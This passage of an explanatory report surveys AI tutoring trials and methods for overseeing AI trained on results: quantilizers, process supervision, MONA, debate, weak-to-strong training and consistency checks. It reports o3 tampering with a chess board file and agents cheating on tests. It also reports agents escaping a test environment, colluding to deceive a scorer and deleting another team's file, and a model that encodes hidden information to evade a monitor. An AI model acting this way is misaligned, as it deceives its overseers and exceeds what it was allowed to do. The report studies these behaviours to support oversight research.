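10.8 × 0.0086 = 0.09

The measured gain of 0.08 falls between the two, so the AI tutor may have contributed nothing, though it may also have contributed a little.

### Tutors that students ignore

Khanmigo had little chance to make a difference because students seldom used it. In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match sent it at least one message, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Of the messages, 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically soon after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

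Students ask human tutors few questions too, as VanLehn's review found, but a human tutor can start the conversation. In the LearnLM trial, a chat began whenever a student in the tutoring group got a unit's first question wrong. Starting chats this way may explain much of the gap between the two trials, since a student who ignores a tutor cannot learn from it, even if teachers rate its messages highly.

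Use was even lower in a study of an AI reading tutor in two American school districts. Students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions, but according to LA School Report they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), the researcher Carly Robinson says students didn't use the tutor enough to show whether it works.

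An AI tutor can also do harm by replacing something better. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large American university, comparing sections of the same course with and without access to an AI tutor. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Participation on the course's online platform fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated academic losses were greater among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

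The researchers suggest that the tutor displaced other learning activities. This was less likely in Tennessee, where students used Khanmigo during compulsory sessions and attendance was 94% in both groups. If the university grades included credit for participation, some of the fall in grades could reflect lower participation rather than less learning. A test that every section took under the same conditions would help separate the two explanations.

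*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. The college study had this outcome, but in the other, a little AI-supported practice seemed to help struggling middle-school students. Differences between research teams therefore cannot fully explain why results conflict.

The trials support AI tutors most strongly when a person checks the messages or the tutor delivers the whole lesson, and much less when a chatbot is simply made available. Stanford SCALE finds that there is less evidence for tutoring the less directly people are involved. Susanna Loeb, who directs Stanford's tutoring research centre, says in Stanford SCALE's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that no solid research shows that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States.

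### Training on simulated students

Finding out whether a student has learned something takes much longer than checking a mathematical answer, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply to tutoring. Some researchers therefore train tutors on a substitute for measured learning, and Adak and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) had a tutor hold conversations with a simulated student, played by another model. They found a conflict between two aims. When they put more weight on the student solving the problem straight away, the tutor gave away more solutions. When they set stricter standards for teaching, fewer problems got solved. A simplified reward shows why:

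reward = share of problems the simulated student solves − λ × share of conversations that give the answer away

Suppose students solve 95% of problems with a tutor who always gives the answer, and 75% with a tutor who asks guiding questions and gives the answer away 5% of the time. If λ is 0.1, giving the answer earns a reward of 0.85 and guiding earns 0.745, so training favours giving the answer. If λ is 0.5, the rewards are 0.45 and 0.725, so training favours guiding. λ therefore sets how much weight a teacher's idea of good teaching has relative to the solve rate.

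Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to give replies that scored well on both teaching quality and a model's prediction of whether the student's next answer would be correct. The prediction is a more direct measure of learning than a rating alone, but the next answer is still a proxy. In the LearnLM trial, students with supervised AI help got 93.0% of their second attempts right, but 66.2% of the first questions in the next unit.

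Both methods also depend on the model of the student being realistic. A language model that plays a struggling student may already know the mathematics, or may follow an explanation far better than a real student would. These invented figures show what can happen:

| Tutor's method | Simulated student solves a new problem | Real student solves a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the full solution | 90% | 40% |
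| Asks guiding questions | 80% | 55% |

Reinforcement learning would train this tutor to explain full solutions, although real students learn more from the questions. If the developers then tested it with the same simulated student, the tutor's score would rise and nothing would alert them to the mistake.

A simulator can also mislead in the other direction. If the simulated student answers every question thoughtfully, training will favour tutors that ask long series of questions. Real students in Tennessee often replied "idk" or nothing, and students in the LearnLM trial lost patience. The self-play programs in *Overcooked* failed with people for a similar reason.

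Adak and colleagues recommend checking simulated students against the behaviour of real ones. A simulator needs to react to different kinds of teaching as a student would, not just sound like one. They also describe a program by Chung and colleagues (2026) that used reinforcement learning to adjust the difficulty of practice problems for real high-school students. After five months, those students did better on a final exam taken without help than students who had practised in a fixed order.

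## What overseers lose when systems stop imitating people

The teachers who checked LearnLM's messages could usually tell what a message was for, because teachers write similar messages themselves. People who oversee a system trained on results may not have this advantage. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system that copies people mostly does what people have done in similar situations.
2. Overseers have long experience of how people behave, so they know roughly how badly things can go and can usually recognise the reasons behind an action.
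3. A system trained on results keeps any behaviour that earns the reward, even if no person has ever behaved that way.
4. Some routes to the reward are ones that nobody would approve, and overseers may not recognise them.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win a game against the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's model o3 never won by playing chess, but in 88% of its runs it tampered with the game, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. A program that only copied the moves in human game records would have lost. Researchers call cheating like o3's reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

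### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showed in a 2016 workshop paper how imitation can put an exact limit on harm. The abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), imagines a program that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable action happens to cause a crash, a program that always picks the most profitable action will cause one every time. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, works like this:

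1. Start with a base distribution P, which gives each action the probability that a person would take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Keep the best actions, down to the point where their combined probability under P is q, for example 1%.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to P.

The last step divides the probability of every remaining action by q, and all other actions drop to zero. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. If harm is never negative, it follows that

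expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P

With q at 1%, expected harm rises at most a hundredfold. If one in a million human trades would cause a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's trades would. The rate reaches that limit only if every trade that causes a crash ranks in the top 1%.

The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The Diplomacy programs' penalty for departing from human play is looser, because it limits the average departure and not how much more likely any single action can become.

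The bound is only as reliable as P, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. In practice, designers would have to use an imitation model. If the model mistakenly gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to something no person would do, a quantilizer with q at 1% could do it one time in a hundred. Designers would also be tempted to keep lowering q, because this seems to improve performance until something goes badly wrong.

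### Rewarding steps instead of results

Another approach, called process supervision, lets a system go beyond what people do but rewards it for steps that people approve instead of for results. Researchers first tested it on mathematics problems.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on school arithmetic problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people look for reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. In each case below, a separate reward model helped choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

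| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the final answer only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from a model that predicts whether the answer will be right | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Copying human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions, then rewards for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Checking only the final answers would have missed most of the difference between these methods. The reasoning figures are uncertain. Depending on whether one or both graders had to find a mistake, the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the 3.8% anywhere from 0.5% to 7.1%. The second row is surprising because its reward model learned only from final answers, yet its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the final results.

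*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more human labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model learned to predict these labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, and if one step falls to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25.

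When this model picked the best of many solutions, its choice was correct for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. These results show that step labels help to identify good answers. But Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the results cannot show how a model would behave if it were rewarded for pleasing the people who label steps.

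Labelling steps is expensive, so later researchers automated it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six attempts out of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. Because the score depends entirely on results, it no longer reflects a human's opinion of the step.

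### MONA

Approving each step doesn't prevent cheating if a step also earns credit for what happens later. A model can learn steps that look harmless one at a time but together lead to a reward it should not get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The two methods reward an action as follows:

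ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The model can still learn to plan ahead under MONA, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The overseer does not have to detect cheating, because the model gets no extra reward for making a later cheat possible.

In one experiment, the Google DeepMind team had a language model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. Ten correct tests could all use triangles that do, and a program that always answers "True" would pass every one. Some invented scores, with the team's weight of 0.1 for the tests, show the incentive:

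| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with the total reward, so the model learns to write trivial ones. Under MONA, the tests earn 0.1 either way. In the experiment, the model trained in the ordinary way earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

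The experiment was artificial, with only two steps and a model that the team had instructed to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, so the model can still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It also does not stop a model from taking actions that merely look good to the overseer.

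Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as copying an expert if the approval reflects how much reward the expert would go on to earn. They accept that it will usually earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning and would probably never have found AlphaGo's move 37, whose value surprised the best human players. Partly for this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

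The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. Cheating returned when the team calculated approval by having a fixed copy of a model finish the task and scoring the result. Math-Shepherd's scores have the same weakness, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out such methods.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The program moves boxes on a small grid and is meant to push one into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects this, so a program that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original results, ordinary training produced a program that cheated this way in 91.5% of games. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the program never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of games. With the best learned overseer, it also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of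 the time. Heath had trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original. A program that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover the cheat, so the result is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

### How often agents cheat

Developers now train many AI agents on results, and several organisations measure how often these agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures and describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

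| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be chance, and suggests that training on results need not produce frequent cheating, at least of the kinds these scenarios detect. The scenarios do not compare training methods, so they cannot show how much of the cheating comes from rewarding results. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

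Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% cheated without having seen another agent do so.

A low rate of cheating can still produce many incidents when a company runs many agents. At a rate of 0.8%, about ten out of 1,200 agents would cheat. Faisal describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they were not supposed to use, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

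Measured cheating rates include only the cheating that is detected. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to search records of its tests for prohibited actions, and it treats the counts as lower limits because the monitor may miss some. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that every leading model the institute tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, and that the institute warned that more capable models could find cheats that are harder to detect. A fall in a model's measured rate could therefore mean that it is cheating less or that its cheating is harder to detect.

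*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a judge. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use those loopholes, but an agent may also find one that the designers did not plant.

### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Overseers could tolerate unfamiliar methods more easily if a system explained them clearly. But rewards for correct answers don't encourage clear explanations, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read.

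Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to reverse this loss of readability by training three kinds of model against each other. A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" one learns to write wrong solutions that fool it. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky model's. Skill in writing for a reader can therefore also make wrong answers harder to catch.

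Readable text can also carry information that readers do not notice. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on each loan. The team had arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never mentioned nationality but made better decisions than anyone could have made without knowing it.

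The AI that rewrote the applications had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application gave the nationality as Welsh, the AI wrote that this was a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the team changed only the nationality to English, it wrote a warning that the applicant had very little disposable income. For an AI trained with MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the decisions.

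In the experiment, the reward for correct decisions was evidently enough to make the model signal nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, which might seem to have taught the model to hide it. But the team once reversed the penalty by accident, and the model still used tone even though mentioning nationality would have earned a reward. The problem may be growing, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

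### The case against relying on imitation

People make mistakes, lie and cheat, and a system that copies them will do the same. The quantilizer's bound limits harm only relative to the harm people would cause, so it offers little protection against harm that people often cause. If people take some profitable but dishonest action 1% of the time, and it ranks above every other action, a quantilizer with q at 1% will take it every time, a hundredfold increase and the most the bound allows.

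Copying can spread bad behaviour among AI agents. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The bound also weakens quickly over a long task. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% at each of three steps can make a sequence of actions a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as it was among people. A sequence people would produce once in a million attempts could become certain. Designers could avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once, but they would then need an accurate model of the long plans people make. Plain imitation has a similar problem. If an imitator has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of doing something no person would do, the chance that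 it does so at least once in a thousand steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Imitation also reduces performance, most of all on the discoveries that make these systems valuable. A human would choose AlphaGo's move 37 one time in 10,000. A quantilizer with q at 1% would play it only one time in a hundred, even if it ranked the move first. The same restriction would apply to an unusual protein or a new idea for a proof. Farquhar and colleagues add that distance from human behaviour does not measure danger. For example, a strange move in Go is harmless, but a fraudulent email may look ordinary.

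Finally, a well-measured outcome can be fairer than an expert's opinion. The network trained on patients' reports of knee pain explained more of Black patients' additional pain than radiologists' grades did. If radiologists had approved its work step by step, they might well have trained this advantage out of it. Health spending, by contrast, was easy to measure but was the wrong outcome to predict. The knee network was also fairly safe to train on results because it could only return a number, whereas an agent that can edit files or send messages has many more ways to reach its reward.

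## Methods for judging work that experts cannot do themselves

Go programs and models that write formal proofs are easy to score because checking their work takes much less skill than doing it. A beginner can count the points at the end of a Go game, and Lean's kernel can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. For a task such as choosing an economic policy, people may be unable to find the best answer or to recognise it. Rewarding individual steps doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to recognise a good step. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not do or check unaided.

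In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) borrow a distinction from computer science between problems that a computer can solve quickly (P) and problems whose solutions it can check quickly (NP). Expert agreement suits tasks that people can do themselves, which are like problems in P, and expert approval suits tasks where people can only recognise a good result, which are like problems in NP. Neither works when an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to find without help.

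### Tests with non-experts

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that oversight methods are, by definition, meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate. This makes the methods hard to test, so researchers usually pick questions that somebody can answer and give them to judges who can't. In a design called sandwiching, the model knows more than the judges but less than a group of experts. The judges use the model to answer the questions, and the experts mark their answers.

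Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment in which an answer key took the place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model before answering. They scored substantially higher than the model alone, and higher than they did without it. Copying the model's answers would only have matched its score, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes.

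The design replaces expert approval with the judgement of non-experts who have help, and measures how close they come to the experts. It cannot test a system that is better than every expert, because nobody could mark that system's answers. An unreliable model is also easier to judge than one that training has rewarded for persuading people.

### Splitting a question into parts

People can often judge the parts of a question that is too large to judge as a whole. Someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system, for example, could ask separately which costs less, which serves passengers better and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost splits further, into building and maintenance. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a training method on this idea, called iterated amplification. It repeats four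 steps:

1. A person receives a question and writes simpler subquestions.
2. Copies of the current AI system answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The system trains to produce the combined answer directly.

In iterated amplification, the system answers at random at first, so it learns only from questions that a person can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can use its answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and the system learns from the results. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way by copying the results of its own search, but it could also check its estimates against who won the game. Iterated amplification has no such check, so it relies on the person to split the questions sensibly and combine the answers well.

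Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a table assigns each of 64 numbers a next number, and the system must work out where a given number of moves will lead. To find where 12 moves lead, one can ask where six moves lead, and then where six more lead from there. A system that can answer six-move questions can therefore help produce training answers for 12-move ones. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

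A hand-written program split the questions in these experiments, so the results show that the training procedure works but not that people can split real questions usefully. Mistakes can also build up. If an answer depends on 64 smaller answers and each is right 99% of the time, all 64 are right only 53% of the time.

Iterated amplification measures success by agreement with a person who has many assistants, rather than with an expert working alone. The experiments involved no human judges, so they could not test whether the method lets people oversee a system more capable than they are.

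### How debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, without having to think of these points or compare every possible holiday.

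A question about prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the three.
2. Alice divides the three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
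3. Alice divides the two into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second of these.
4. Alice has to say which number is prime, and picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge does a few additions and checks one number. Halving a range of about a billion numbers until one is left would take only 30 rounds of debate.

Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim that needs testing. In the example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and finding out could take as much work as counting the primes. The original theory allowed the honest debater an unrealistic amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even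 against a dishonest one with exponentially more. This is a mathematical result about idealised debates, so it can't show how well people would judge real ones.

In the first experiment, the judge was an image-recognition program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal. These programs always revealed genuine pixels, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

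### Judges' accuracy with and without debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debates in English. Language models argued for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers also tested "consultancy", in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can ask the model questions.

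| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In tests with language-model judges, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate when they debated another model, but less accurate when they acted as consultants, with no model arguing the other side.

The judges in this experiment lacked only the story, and a genuine quotation can often settle a question about a story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. In most of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The judges were language models, mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when nothing was hidden from the judges, it gave them little or no advantage over answering the question directly.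 The comparison with direct answering matters more, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat.

In the same study, the models chose which answer to defend. A consultant, arguing without an opponent, convinced the judge as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When there was an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers.

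In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic assess whether each solution was right, and a weaker model, the judge, make the final decision. The critic improved the decisions in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

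Debate can help human judges where it does not help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical topics before human judges who were not experts in them. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Guessing would have given 50%, so the judges were still often wrong. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

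Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

### Training a model by debate

All these experiments used debate to judge finished models, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train one. The model wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and also played a critic that argued a solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the model received a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

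| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the weak judge alone and training with correct answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy close to its peak during longer training. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. On a task where nobody knows the answers, engineers could not see accuracy falling, so they would not know when to stop training.

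The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this, but it may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless designers restrict the players.

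In debate, a less expert judge decides who won the argument, instead of an expert approving the answer. None of these studies tested debate on a system better than every available human judge, because each used questions whose answers people already knew or could check.

### Weak-to-strong training

Another approach accepts that supervisors will make mistakes and tries to train a model that doesn't copy them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human supervisor:

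1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.

The recovery score is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

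If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the score is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. The student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time and would score 0.

A student model can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the labels mainly need to show it which task to do. Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they copied only because they were more consistent, while these students could also use knowledge that their supervisors lacked.

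| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard language tests | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last result is the most worrying because a chatbot's reward model does this job. Burns and colleagues improved the results on language tests by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. No single method worked on every task.

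The set-up may make the problem look easier than it will be. The students had been trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for abilities beyond human level. Future models may also be very good at predicting what a person would say, so they would copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than the students could copy a small model's.

Weak-to-strong training uses labels known to be unreliable instead of relying on agreement with experts. Researchers need correct answers to set the ceiling for the recovery score, so they have not been able to test the method on tasks that no person can judge.

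Later work has found limits and improvements. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that a poor supervisor limits the student, and warns that too much training on the supervisor's labels teaches the student the supervisor's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more of the supervisor's labels eventually eliminated the gain. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes that the student learn which labels to trust.

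In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents. On a task of predicting which chat replies people prefer, the agents reached a recovery of 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score calculated from the correct answers, which overseers of a superhuman system would not have. The agents also found shortcuts, such as noticing on a mathematics task that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it made no significant difference.

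### Consistency checks

An overseer can sometimes prove that a system has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one forecast must be wrong, because a team can't win without getting past the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this into a general test. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and looks for cases where the system's answers are not.

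Researchers tested the consistency of the superhuman chess engine Leela, which rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Some changes to a position cannot affect who should win. For example, a board without pawns can be rotated or reflected if castling is no longer possible. Playing the only legal move doesn't change the expected result, and playing the best move should hardly change it.

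| What the testers changed | Positions tested | Rating moved by over 0.1 | Rating moved by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Played Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Played the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapped the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

A change of 0.5 on this scale is a quarter of the difference between a loss and a win. Leela was that inconsistent on about 180 of the 200,000 boards without pawns. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Its estimate fell to zero after that move, which allowed White to force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only three to seven. A program that searched for inconsistent positions found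 up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Similarly, a trained adversary found weaknesses in KataGo that ordinary games had not revealed.

Consistency checks replace expert agreement as a way to judge single decisions. A contest result measures an engine's strength over whole games but doesn't show which moves were mistakes. Of the methods in this section, only consistency checks have been tested on a system better than every human judge.

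Passing the consistency check proves very little, however, because a chess engine that rated every position as 0 would be consistent but useless. A failure shows that at least one of two answers is wrong, but not which one. Testers also need to know a rule that the true answers must satisfy, and such rules are easier to find in chess than in fields such as economic policy.

### Larger gaps in ability

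A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the system may fail when the judge is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games in which one language model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it. They worked out how success in each game depends on a model's general ability, which they took from its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

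They also considered overseeing in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Each stage is easier than a single large jump, but every stage has to succeed. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 Elo points. In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent has an expected score of about 0.09.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
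|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Success falls further when the system under oversight is stronger. Debate's figure is also less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guessed between two sides would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger models in the main debate test were better judges but no better at misleading a judge.

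The estimates come from curves fitted to these games and models, so they are a weak guide to real oversight. A model pretending to escape may behave differently from one that can actually escape, and Engels and colleagues note that many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to people. The study did not test human overseers or systems that outperform them.

### Judges that share the same errors

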